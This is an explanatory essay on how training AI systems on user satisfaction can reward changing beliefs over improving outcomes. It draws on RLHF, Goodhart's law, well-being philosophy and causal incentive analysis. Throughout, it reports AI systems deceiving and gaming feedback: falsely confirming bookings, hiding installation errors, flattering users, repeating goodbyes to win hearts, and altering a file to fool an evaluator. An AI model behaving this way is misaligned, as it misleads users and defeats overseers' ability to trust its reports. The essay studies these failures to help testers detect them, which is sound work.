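# Changing beliefs versus changing outcomes when AI is optimized for human satisfaction

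## Two ways to raise a satisfaction score

Companies train and judge many AI systems on human satisfaction, using signals such as a thumbs-up on a chatbot's answer, a star rating, a choice of one reply over another, or a return visit the next day. A system can raise such a score by improving a person's situation, or by improving their opinion of a situation that has stayed the same or become worse. The score alone does not show which happened. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) draws the same contrast between persuading someone and helping them find out what is true, and between raising their reported life satisfaction and helping them live well. The first goal in each pair is easier to measure, so trial and error reaches it more easily.

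Take a travel assistant, a chatbot with access to an airline's booking tool. A user asks it for a flight to New York, and the tool returns an error. The assistant replies that the booking went through, and the user, who can see the chat but not the tool, clicks thumbs-up. (Chat models learned to tell exactly this lie when Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained them on the approval of simulated users.)

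The user's *situation* is how things actually are, and in this case there is no seat. Their *assessment* is what they believe and feel about their situation, and they believe they are flying to New York. The *satisfaction signal* is the click, which is the only thing the training process receives.

People can be more or less satisfied than their situation warrants. *Knowing What's Good for You*, a philosophy piece from LSE, describes two hypothetical people. Delphine wants real love and friendship and innocently mistakes something else for them. Hillary has what she wants but does not know it and feels no better for it. Delphine would score higher on a satisfaction survey.

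The signal is a loose guide even to the user's assessment. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that users of Meta's chatbot put a heart on only about 0.1% of its messages, often just to end a conversation warmly. A lack of feedback is even harder to interpret. Someone who reads an AI summary above search results and leaves without clicking may have found the answer or given up. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (2026) found that fixed rules for interpreting such behaviour carried over poorly to these summaries.

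### Three routes to a higher score

The first way to raise the score is to improve the person's situation in a way they notice. For example, an assistant books a seat, and the user reads the confirmation and gives a good rating. If the assistant corrects a misspelled name on the ticket without the user noticing, it has helped the user, but the correction doesn't raise the score.

The second route changes only the assessment. The false confirmation does this, at least at the moment of the click, but this route does not require a lie. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave about 400 people one of four versions of the same language model, differing only in their instructions, either to discuss policy questions or to get feedback on emails they had drafted. People found the version told to put accuracy ahead of agreement less respectful and less satisfying than the other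 three. But in the email study, the quality of the final drafts did not differ significantly between versions, although with roughly 50 writers per version the study could have missed a small difference.

On the third route, the system changes a person's belief, which changes their decision and, through it, their situation. Most advice works this way, and people act on advice from AI. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which people reported following a chatbot's suggestions about health, careers and relationships after a 20-minute conversation. It also cites evidence that people do not follow AI advice blindly, since few adopted moral advice that came with bad reasons.

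The third route can end well or badly. Naveed and Fain describe earlier work on personal conflicts, in which a flattering AI made people more convinced of their own side and less willing to repair the relationship. In one simulation by Williams and colleagues, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, more users went ahead, and their ratings rose because the simulation gave them a pleasant first experience. Williams and colleagues call that setup unrealistic, but it still shows how a person's own choice could raise the score while harming their real interests.

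The flight case is an example of the second route when the user clicks thumbs-up, but it has become an example of the third by the day of departure. A user who believes the false confirmation stops looking for seats and learns the truth at the airport, long after the thumbs-up went into the training data.

Suppose the assistant had truthfully said that the booking failed and that another airline still has seats. That message also works by changing a belief. It may well earn a thumbs-down, even though it is the one that gets the user to New York. So a tester can't count every belief change as harm, because that would treat honest reports of failure, correct diagnoses and useful lessons as harmful. Checking accuracy isn't enough either, since people sometimes make poor decisions on true information. A tester has to check the belief against the facts and, separately, look at what the person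 did and how it turned out.

### Four kinds of changed assessment

Even when the situation stays put, "the assessment changed" covers several quite different events. A crude formula helps to sort them:

rating ≈ perceived situation − standard + mood

A person's satisfaction rating depends on what they think they have, what they think they ought to have, and how they feel when they give the rating. This is a qualitative description and isn't meant for calculation.

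The second route includes honest reassurance, which makes the user's perception of the situation more accurate. Suppose a user worries that 50 minutes is too short to change planes, and the assistant correctly explains that both flights use the same terminal. The explanation raises the rating without changing the trip, and there is nothing wrong with that.

A belief can also become less accurate, as with the false confirmation. Both kinds of change feel the same to the person, and a before-and-after survey can't distinguish them without an outside fact to compare with. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) recorded people's stance and strength of belief before and after they read an AI's answer, in a fact-checking task and an opinion task. Both tasks can show that a belief changed, but only the fact-checking task has a correct answer that could show whether the belief became more accurate.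 Participants also misread which side the AI had taken often enough to affect who appeared to have changed their mind.

A changed standard or preference is harder to judge. The assistant might convince the user that a nine-hour layover is normal at this price, or that Boston would be nicer anyway. The essay *What we talk about when we talk about life satisfaction* uses the married Soviet spies in the television series *The Americans* to show how much standards and interpretations can affect a rating. In its hypothetical example, the wife rates her life 9 out of 10 because she finds meaning in the mission, and the husband rates his 1, though their circumstances are about the same and neither is wrong about the facts. If an AI moved someone from the husband's outlook to the wife's, observers might disagree about whether that person had become wiser or more resigned.

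A better mood can raise a rating without changing the user's beliefs or standards. A cheerful sign-off makes a positive click more likely but doesn't improve the user's flight. For someone who opened a chat because they were lonely, though, feeling better may be much of what they came for, so improving their mood partly improves their situation. A single friendly reply can affect a user's emotions, beliefs and preferences, all of which Williams and colleagues list as things a system can exploit to get good feedback.

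### How a signal becomes a target

None of this would matter much if companies only read satisfaction scores. They also train on them.

The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In its simple form, an evaluator, who may be a paid rater or a user, sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. Developers collect many of these picks and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. The chat model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the chat model to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the same last step for ChatGPT, using several reward signals, including correctness, safety, and whether users like the answer.

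The usual mathematical assumption is that the evaluator picks answer A over answer B with probability

P(A over B) = σ(β × (G(A) − G(B)))

Here G is the value of an answer, β measures how reliably the evaluator's picks follow value, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. When β is 1, the evaluator picks each of two equally valuable answers half the time, an answer that is better by one point about 73% of the time, and an answer that is better by two points about 88% of the time. Reward modelling works backwards, inferring the differences in value from the picks.

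The trouble is in G. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, point out that the evaluator compares what they believe happened, which is the true value only if they can see everything. Their example is an assistant that fails to install some software and sends the error message to a place where the computer discards it. The evaluator sees a clean log next to one with an error in it and prefers the clean log. The reward model faithfully learns that preference, and training then produces clean logs. (One result is what the paper calls deceptive inflation, in which a system looks better to the evaluator than it is.)

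A company can also train on what users do instead of on paid raters' judgments. Han and colleagues did this at Meta with heart reactions, training a reward model on a million examples to predict the chance that a message would receive a heart. They then trained the chat model against three reward models at once, for helpfulness, safety and hearts, drawing four candidate answers at a time and learning from the best. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the version with the heaviest weight on hearts received 28% more of them, an increase from about 1 heart per thousand messages to 1.28. The model's tone became bubblier, and its helpfulness score fell by 16%. That score came from a reward model trained on annotators' preferences, so the fall does not prove that users got worse help. It does mean that users giving hearts and annotators stating preferences were rewarding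 different things.

Recommender systems, which choose the posts, films or job adverts a person sees, also optimize for people's reactions, by ranking items. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) describes the basic method as predicting a score for every pairing of user and item, then showing the items with the highest scores. On the social network X, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026), the score combines predictions of many reactions, including likes, replies, time spent on a post, blocks and reports, each with its own weight. What the user does next becomes data for later predictions. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) says this approach assumes that behaviour shows what people want, need or value, and objects that clicks and views over-represent quick, emotional reactions.

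The gap is easy to see in job adverts, because a recommended job helps only if the person applies and gets it. *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (2026) derives the best ranking score by multiplying the chance that the person applies, the chance that they are hired if they do, and the expected gain from the job. Suppose a glamorous job has a 50% chance of attracting an application, a 1% chance of being offered to the applicant, and a gain of 10, for a score of 0.05. A duller job with chances of 20% and 20% and a gain of 4 scores 0.16. A system that ranks by appeal would put the glamorous job first, and the job-seeker might well enjoy that list more.

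### Goodhart's law

The general pattern is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. As *Embedded Agency* (2019) recounts, he observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. The familiar version, quoted in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

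How badly optimizing a satisfaction score fails depends on the errors in the score. *On Goodhart's law* defines the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the real goal and ξ is everything else that moves the measure. If G and ξ follow bell curves of equal width and an answer scores 4 points above average, 2 of those points come from G on average. Picking the top-scoring answer therefore still improves G, but by only half as much as M. If ξ instead produces extreme values more often than G does (the paper uses power-law distributions), the highest scores come mostly from error, and among them a higher M goes with a lower G. For satisfaction scores, much therefore depends on whether some rare replies please people enormously without helping them, as a convincing false confirmation seems to.

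*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) describes four types of Goodhart failure identified by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. In *regressional* failures, the measure only partly reflects the goal, as when a coach picks basketball players by height alone. In *extremal* failures, the measure tracks the goal over the ordinary range but not at the extremes. *Causal* failures come from changing something that accompanies the goal without producing it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. If informative answers tend to be long, a reward model may learn to favour length, and training then produces longer answers that are no better. *Adversarial* failures happen when something games the measure.

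Meta's training on hearts is a causal example from a live product. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart, since people tend to give hearts when a conversation ends. As the weight on hearts increased, the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the most heavily trained version sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who had not left. Before that training, the heart predictor's scores had correlated at 0.95 with the hearts users gave across ten earlier versions of the chatbot. The predictor also continued to predict correctly whether the share of messages getting hearts would rise or fall, but the link between hearts and a good conversation weakened as the chatbot was optimized for hearts.

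The makers of the coding tool Cursor are more optimistic about live feedback. They turn users' responses into rewards and can release a new version of their model, Composer, as often as every five hours. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it had not written. They noticed this and changed the reward. They argue that real users with work to finish are hard to fool for long, so they soon expose each trick as a fault to fix. That is plausible for code, which tends to break in front of the person who asked for it, but much less reassuring for a flight booked for next month, when a mistake may not show up until the trip.

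OpenAI had a similar experience in April 2025, when it released a ChatGPT update whose training included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users who tried it before release seemed to like it. But OpenAI began withdrawing it within days because it flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The company thinks the ratings probably contributed to this behavior.

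OpenAI and Meta did not set out to build models that flatter users, and the models did not need to intend it either, because selection during training is enough to produce flattery. In an invented example, 3 in every 100 replies to a failed booking happen to claim success, and those 3 get the thumbs-ups. If each round of training doubles the odds of such a reply, it will make up about half of all replies after five rounds. Williams and colleagues used a similar process. They began with a model that already had safety training and relied on random variation in its replies to produce higher-scoring behaviour. Harmful behaviour became established within a few rounds.

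## Deciding what counts as a better outcome

To find out whether an AI system improved someone's situation or only their assessment of it, a tester first needs an *outcome measure*, one that doesn't depend on what the person thinks of the situation. This is easy for the failed flight booking, because the tester can check whether the airline has a seat in the user's name. It is much harder for a career decision, a news feed or a conversation about a divorce, because people can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether the user ended up better off.

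Philosophers use *well-being* to mean what is good for a person in itself, not just as a means to something else, and they disagree about what it consists of. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* recounts how Derek Parfit set out the standard division of answers in 1984. Well-being might depend on how a person's life feels, whether they get what they want, or whether they have certain things that are good for people regardless of how they feel or what they want. Each answer requires a different measure, so choosing a measure means favoring one of the answers.

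### Three accounts of well-being

On a mental-state view, only experiences are intrinsically good or bad for a person. The best-known version is hedonism, which measures well-being as pleasure minus pain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* explains that hedonism is appealing because what is good for a person seems closely tied to what seems good to them. It is hard to see how something could benefit a person who gets no enjoyment from it.

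A hedonist can object to the false flight confirmation, because the user's pleasure lasts only until the airport and the misery there counts too. A false belief that is never discovered is a harder case. Delphine, the hypothetical woman, mistakes something else for love and friendship. If she never finds out, and the real thing would have felt no better, a hedonist has to conclude that she has lost nothing.

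Desire theorists disagree, because they hold that a person does well when they get what they want. Delphine wants to be loved, not just to believe that she is, so on this view her life is going worse than she thinks. This account lets each person decide what is good for them. It also suited economists, who found pleasure hard to measure and to compare between people, but could infer how people ranked their preferences from what they chose.

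Choices can be badly informed, though. The encyclopedia describes a young man raised in a monastery who could leave to work as a cook or a gardener. He stays because he has no idea what either life would be like. Many desire theorists therefore count only what a person would want if they knew the relevant facts. But John Rawls gives the example of a brilliant mathematician who knows all her options and still wants above all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. Some philosophers accept that this would be the best life for her.

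Those who can't accept it may prefer an objective list, on which things such as knowledge and friendship are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Delphine lacks friendship, and if knowledge is on the list, her mistake also makes her worse off. Critics usually complain that such lists are elitist, since somebody has to write one and it may include things a person neither wants nor enjoys. A hybrid version counts friendship or knowledge only when the person also wants it or takes pleasure in it. A person can also believe in a list without wanting to impose it on anyone, because a theory of what is good for people doesn't by itself justify interfering with them.

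### The experience machine

The standard argument against mental-state views is Robert Nozick's experience machine, from 1974. The machine can give a person any experience they like, such as writing a great novel or being loved, and once connected they don't know they are on it. Nozick thought it would be a mistake to plug in, because people want to do things, not just feel as if they are doing them. Most respondents agreed with him in two surveys described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, with 84% and 71% refusing to plug in. If only experience mattered, they would be turning down a better life. An AI that keeps its users happy with false reports offers a small part of what the machine does.

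Hedonists can reasonably reply that people do value real achievements for their own sake, but that this attitude itself produces pleasure, since someone who chases pleasure directly can't get absorbed in a book or a game. The intuition against the experience machine would then be useful to have without being a guide to what is ultimately good.

The survey results also depend on how the question is framed. De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, told students that they were already on a machine and asked whether they wanted to leave. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts the share who chose reality at 13%. De Brigard attributes this to *status quo bias*, a preference for leaving things as they are, and concludes that refusing to plug in is no evidence that people value contact with reality. But the groups had only about 24 students each, and one version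 told students that their real life was in a maximum-security prison, which gave them a good reason to stay on the machine even if they valued reality.

In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2014) tried to remove the bias by asking about a stranger who had already spent half their life connected to the machine. In this version, 55% chose the machine for the stranger. Weijers also found that about a third of those who refused Nozick's original offer had not accepted the thought experiment's assumptions. For instance, some worried that the machine would break.

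Roger Crisp and Eden Lin compare two lives that feel identical from the inside, one real and one on a machine, so that nobody has to plug in or unplug. In Shelly Kagan's version, which has no machine, a businessman is happy because he believes that his family loves him and his colleagues respect him. He is right in one life, but in the other they are all deceiving him for their own gain. Most readers think the life in which he is right is better, whereas a hedonist has to call the two equal. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer reply that moral judgments distort the comparison, because a person in the real world also does some good for others.

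People object less to an unearned good mood than to living in a false world. When Hindriks and Douven replaced the experience machine with a pill that improves a person's mood without changing their perception, the share of people who would accept rose from 29% to 53%. This is a reason for testers to record mood and false beliefs separately.

In most practical cases, a tester can leave the philosophical dispute open because a missing seat, a bug in payroll software or a wrong diagnosis is a bad outcome on all three accounts. The accounts disagree when a falsehood is never discovered and harms nothing else. In those cases, it is safer to count the false belief as a loss, since a user who prefers comfort to the truth can say so in advance.

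### When the AI changes what a person wants

Desire theories have a problem when an assistant can change what people want, which is called *preference shift*, even though they seem to suit an assistant whose job is to do what people ask. Parfit imagined a drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong craving for it every morning, with a free supply to satisfy the craving. If well-being simply grows with each satisfied desire, taking up the drug increases well-being. By the same reasoning, a recommender system that gives people a taste for whatever it can easily supply would count as benefiting them.

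Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, worked out what this means for anyone who has to give such a system a goal. Developers usually assume a single reward function, a fixed rule that scores each action. In the dynamic-reward model of Carroll and colleagues, the score also depends on the person's cognitive state, θ, which covers their preferences, beliefs and emotions at the time. The system's actions can change θ. Over H steps, the total is

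total = R<sub>θ</sub>(action 1) + R<sub>θ</sub>(action 2) + … + R<sub>θ</sub>(action H)

and the developer has to decide which θ to use at each step: the one the person started with, the one they have at that moment, or the one they end up with.

Their main example is Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. He initially values each one the system shows him at −100 and each time it leaves him alone at 10. Seeing them turns him into a believer, who values each one at 100 and each time he is left alone at −100. Suppose the system either leaves him alone three times or shows him conspiracy theories three times.

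| Preferences used for scoring | Leave Bob alone | Show him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Those he started with | 30 | −300 |
| Those he has at each moment | 30 | 100 |
| Those he ends up with | 30 | 300 |

A system that adds up Bob's reactions as they arrive will accept a loss of 100 on the first step to gain 200 on the next two. Carroll and colleagues think that recommender systems trained on clicks over time come closest to working this way. They liken ordinary RLHF, in which evaluators judge an answer after reading it, to scoring by the preferences a person ends up with. By the end Bob is sincerely satisfied, so surveying his opinions then would not reveal a problem.

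Most people would side with the original Bob. Carroll and colleagues then give another example with the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and she doesn't want her AI personal trainer to bother her. Once it has nudged her into exercising, she has more energy and wants it to keep nudging her. Here the later preferences seem to deserve more weight. A formula that uses only the scores can't distinguish Diana from Bob, so it will give the wrong answer for one of them.

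Carroll and colleagues compared eight candidate objectives, and found that each one either permits unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical.

| Objective | How it scores an action | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By the person's preferences at that moment | It pays to turn Bob into a believer |
| Final reward | By the preferences they end up with | It pays to manipulate Bob even in a single step |
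| Initial reward | By the preferences they started with | It can lock in early mistakes |
| Natural shifts | By the preferences they would have had without the AI | The AI can't help them improve on that course, and unwanted influence remains possible |
| Constrained real-time | By current preferences, with any AI-caused shift forbidden | Often only doing nothing is allowed |
| Myopic | By current preferences, one step ahead | Clickbait still pays, and the system is less capable |
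| Privileged | By one set of preferences chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it, and the AI may still push the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | By every set of preferences the person could come to have; none may rate the result below doing nothing | Often only doing nothing is allowed |

Going by a person's original wishes can fail, even though it sounds safest. In another example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that followed his original wishes would push him into poetry and keep him there even though he was unhappy.

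These cases are invented and use convenient numbers, so they prove that each objective can fail but don't show how often it would. Carroll and colleagues also assume that the developer knows everyone's preferences and how they change, which makes the problem easier than it is in practice. They remain cautiously optimistic because people manage to help friends whose preferences change, even without a theory of how to do it.

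Separating beliefs from wants solves part of the problem. If Bob wants conspiracy theories only because he now believes something false, a developer could score actions by what he would want if his beliefs were correct, an option Carroll and colleagues mention. This method is close to the informed version of the desire theory. It doesn't help with Diana, who isn't mistaken about anything.

### Emotional support

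For someone who turns to a chatbot after a breakup, feeling less miserable is part of the outcome, so a tester can't discard self-reports. But the tester can ask people how they feel about their lives separately from how they feel about the chatbot.

*Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné, 2026) randomly assigned 121 adults to one conversation with a chatbot, usually about 20 minutes long, and 133 to surveys alone. The chatbot looks for a painful belief, such as "I'm not good enough", reviews the evidence for and against it, and suggests other ways to see what happened. Distress about the breakup started at an average of about 35 points on a 16-question scale. A week later it had fallen by 9.2 points in the chatbot group and 3.7 in the survey-only group. After about five weeks the falls were 9.8 and 7.3. The gap narrowed mainly because the survey-only group kept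 recovering, so the conversation may have sped up a recovery that would have happened anyway.

The comparison group had no conversation at all, so any sympathetic chat might have worked as well. Only the chatbot group saw a recovery score based on their answers, which could have influenced what they reported later. A third of the participants didn't complete the one-week survey, and the average breakup was already almost 18 months old. The trial can't show whether people's new beliefs were truer than the old ones. One participant stopped taking the blame and concluded that someone they had trusted had failed them. That may well be right, but the chatbot had heard only one side. A distress scale is a reasonable measure of relief but a poor measure of whether someone now understands their relationship better.

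This matters because a chatbot can also comfort people by agreeing with them, as it may when it flatters someone in the middle of a quarrel. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 answer 2,991 Reddit posts from people venting or seeking advice. It answered each post three times, once with no special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a therapist. Two other models scored the replies for soothing, for reframing (offering another view of events) and for endorsing the writer's account of what happened and who was to blame. The friend and therapist versions both soothed more than the default. The friend version also endorsed more and reframed less than the default, while the therapist version did the reverse.

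Chi and colleagues then asked 94 members of the public to rate 90 of the replies. On a scale from 0 to 4, the average helpfulness ratings were 2.87 for the friend version, 2.78 for the therapist and 2.73 for the default, with no detectable difference between them. When raters were asked to look specifically for endorsement, a majority identified it in 18 of the 30 instances that two clinically trained annotators had both marked.

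The versions differed only modestly, so their similar ratings aren't very surprising. The two trained annotators agreed only weakly about endorsement, and endorsement can be the right response when someone has been treated badly. The raters judged first replies to other people's problems, and nobody measured how the replies affected the people who had those problems. Still, a developer who trains on helpfulness ratings like these won't know whether they are rewarding comfort or agreement.

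People's ratings of emotional support from an AI also depend on whether they wanted to talk to one. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather discuss a recent emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, then randomly assigned them one or the other. The 944 people in the main analysis texted with their partner for five minutes. AI partners clearly outscored human partners on empathy and enjoyment only among people who had asked for an AI and got one. Yet when another model scored the AI's replies for empathy, there was no difference between replies to people who had wanted an AI and replies to people who hadn't.

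Shi and colleagues also report a 28-day trial, run with OpenAI, in which participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Here the researchers assigned the topic: personal matters, impersonal matters, or anything the participant liked. Among the 981 people in the final analysis, the share who would choose AI to discuss personal issues rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5% (participants answered the two questions separately and could choose both). Preference for AI rose by 11.6 percentage points in the group assigned personal topics and hardly changed among those assigned impersonal ones.

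Bob and Diana's problem therefore arises with real people. By their later preferences, these users have found a source of support they like, but by their earlier ones, some have drifted away from human company. The change in preference doesn't show whether anyone was better or worse off. The trial also recorded whom people said they would choose, not whom they turned to, and the final analysis covered fewer than half of the 2,539 people who enrolled.

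Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured well-being directly in *Living with AI Companions*. They surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service on which people chat with invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Heavy use at the start did not directly predict lower well-being at the end. People who were still heavy users a year later reported slightly lower well-being and spent less time with others in person. The link through in-person contact was very small. One standard deviation more chatbot use went with 0.17 standard deviations less time with people, and each standard deviation of that time went with about 0.14 standard deviations more well-being. Together, these imply that well-being was about 0.02 standard deviations lower for each standard deviation of chatbot use.

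Nearly 63% of the original group had dropped out by then, and the researchers had not assigned people to use chatbots more or less. Zhang and colleagues also measured in-person contact only in the second survey, alongside well-being, so unhappy people with little company may have turned to chatbots. The study's questions are more useful to a tester than its result, because they ask about loneliness, belonging, support from others and satisfaction with life rather than opinions of the chatbot.

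### Which measure for which task

Whatever the task, the tester should write down how the outcome will be measured before the system can change anyone's mind. The person's first answer needn't be final. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy user who starts out approving of his own unhealthy patterns of thought, and a good therapist wouldn't hold him to that view. But a written starting point makes the change visible, so someone can ask what caused it.

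For bookings, code, forms and other tasks with a checkable result, the user sets the goal in the request, and an outside record, such as the airline's database or software test results, shows whether the system met it. The user's report is good evidence of whether the result is what they meant, but not of whether the task was done.

When an AI gives advice, the user decides what they are trying to achieve, and someone with the relevant knowledge checks the facts. The tester then judges the result by the aims the user had when they asked. Users can give useful feedback on whether the advice was clear right away, but their feedback on whether it was good is much more useful once the results are known.

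Enjoyment is most of the point of films, music and jokes, so the audience sets the standard and their own reports are the best evidence. Asking people afterwards whether their time was well spent is still better than counting what they clicked on.

Evaluating emotional support requires two measures. The first is the user's own report, because people are the best authority on how they feel. A clinician and the user can agree at the start on what should improve, such as distress, sleep or getting back to work, and the user can report on it a week or more later. Evaluators can compare these reports with those of a group that received some other kind of support. The second measure should be a separate check by trained reviewers on whether the chatbot is endorsing doubtful stories, because users have much less authority on questions such as why a former partner left.

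For AI companions, and anything else people use for months, the tester should ask users at the start what they want their lives to contain, including how much time with other people, and then track that. At follow-up, users should also judge the result by their new preferences, and the tester should keep both judgments. If the change is an improvement by both the old and new preferences, it is reasonable to count it as one. If it is an improvement only by the new ones, the tester should report the disagreement instead of averaging the two judgments, unless the person asked beforehand to be changed in that way, as someone does when they hire a personal trainer. The company that profits from the extra use shouldn't decide which judgment counts.

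## Finding where a training signal rewards beliefs instead of results

Once a tester has written down what counts as a good outcome, they can examine the signal that will train the system. They need to know whether the system could raise its reward by changing what someone believes, and whether that would raise it more than doing the job would. They can do most of this analysis on paper, and it takes much less work before training than after.

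### Drawing the paths to the reward

A *causal influence diagram* shows a decision problem as nodes for the system's decision, its reward and the things in between, with an arrow from each node to whatever it directly affects. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) use these diagrams to work out which things a reward-maximizing system could gain by influencing, even if nobody knows how the system works inside.

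One of their examples is a recommender that chooses posts for a user and earns a reward for each click. The posts can lead to clicks in two ways:

posts → clicks

posts → user's opinions → clicks

Because posts can affect clicks through the user's opinions, the recommender may get more clicks by changing those opinions. For instance, emotional users may be easier to predict, so posts that stir up strong emotions could lead to more clicks. Everitt and colleagues call this an *instrumental control incentive* because changing the user's opinions is a means of getting clicks.

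The exact definition uses a thought experiment. Suppose the recommender shows its usual post, but to a user whose opinions are what they would have been after some other post. The change of post can then affect clicks only through opinions. In general, there is an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if, for every policy that maximizes the reward (a policy is a rule for choosing actions), some alternative decision d gives

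E[U with X as it would be under d] ≠ E[U]

where U is the reward and E is its expected value, given what the system knows when it decides.

An incentive can be ruled out without this calculation. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with one decision allows such an incentive on X exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the decision, through X, to the reward, so the system must be able to affect X and X must be useful to control. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a lecturer who wants students to do well in a test and is deciding whether to put a lecture online. The decision affects attendance, which affects test results, so the lecturer has an incentive to control attendance. Illness also affects the results, but the lecturer has no such incentive on it because putting the lecture online doesn't change who falls ill.

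For the travel assistant from the first section, which earns its reward from a thumbs-up, the main paths are:

booking attempt → seat → airline's confirmation → user's belief → thumbs-up

assistant's message → user's belief → thumbs-up

The user's belief is on both paths, so the assistant may have an incentive to influence it. Any signal based on a person's judgment has to pass through their beliefs, even when the assistant does everything right, so this isn't a flaw by itself. The problem is that the path from the message bypasses the seat. A tester can look for this by crossing out the node for the user's situation and checking whether any path to the reward remains. If one does, the system may be able to earn the reward without improving the situation.

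Suppose the developer instead rewards the assistant when the airline's database shows a seat booked for the user. The user's belief can then raise the reward only by helping to get them a seat, as when a user who learns that the booking failed books one themselves. This works only if the assistant can't tamper with the database. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which a language model secretly altered a file, and a simulated evaluator wrongly concluded that the model had completed a checklist.

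Everitt and colleagues also use diagrams to redesign a recommender's reward so that changing users' opinions no longer increases it. But they acknowledge that diagrams can't show how strong an incentive is, and that someone has to know which arrows to draw. A path means only that an incentive is possible for some numerical values. A missing arrow is a worse problem, because a designer who leaves out the arrow from messages to beliefs will wrongly conclude that the signal is safe.

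### Apparent value and true value

To find out whether a possible incentive is a real one, the tester needs a model of how the evaluator turns what they see into feedback. Lang and colleagues provide one for RLHF. It works as follows:

1. The system acts, producing a sequence of events, s.
2. The evaluator sees only an observation, o, such as a log.
3. The evaluator forms a belief, B(s | o), which assigns a probability to each sequence of events that might lie behind the observation.
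4. The evaluator values the observation at the average value of those possibilities, weighted by their probabilities, and compares it with other observations on that basis.

The *true return*, G(s), is the total value of what actually happened. The *apparent return* is what it looks worth to the evaluator:

G<sub>obs</sub>(s) = sum of B(s′ | o) × G(s′) over every possible sequence s′

Lang and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons, an ordinary reward model learns the apparent return G<sub>obs</sub> instead of the actual return G, apart from a constant that doesn't affect training. The system then learns whatever behaviour has the highest average apparent return.

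The evaluator can be wrong in either direction:

overestimation error = G<sub>obs</sub> − G, or 0 if that is negative

underestimation error = G − G<sub>obs</sub>, or 0 if that is negative

A single result can't be both overrated and underrated, but a system that produces many results can have some of each. Averaged over all of them,

apparent value − true value = overestimation − underestimation

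### A worked example

In this invented example, which is simpler than the ones in the paper, an assistant tries to install some software and succeeds half the time. A success is worth 1 to the user, and a failure the assistant reports is worth 0. A hidden failure is worth −0.2, because the user wastes time later working out what went wrong.

Successes and hidden failures both leave a clean log. When the user sees one, they believe with probability 0.8 that the installation worked. A clean log therefore looks worth

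0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−0.2) = 0.76

while a reported failure looks worth 0, which is correct. The assistant can either report its errors or hide them.

| Average per installation | Reports errors | Hides errors |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Apparent value | 0.38 | 0.76 |
| Overestimation error | 0 | 0.48 |
| Underestimation error | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Apparent minus true | −0.12 | 0.36 |

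When either version of the assistant succeeds, the user values the result at 0.76, although it is worth 1. This underestimate of 0.24 occurs half the time, so it averages 0.12. When the installation fails and the assistant hides the errors, the user still values the result at 0.76, although it is worth −0.2. This overestimate of 0.96 also occurs half the time, so it averages 0.48. The bottom row matches the formula, which gives 0 − 0.12 = −0.12 for the honest assistant and 0.48 − 0.12 = 0.36 for the one that hides errors.

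Training on this user's feedback would favor hiding errors. The apparent value doubles from 0.38 to 0.76, while the user loses 0.10 per installation.

Hiding a failure can earn a higher reward even when the user is suspicious of clean logs. It replaces a report that looks worth 0 with a clean log, so it raises the reward whenever the user thinks a clean log is worth more than 0. With these values, that is true whenever the user thinks a clean log has more than a one-in-six chance of meaning success.

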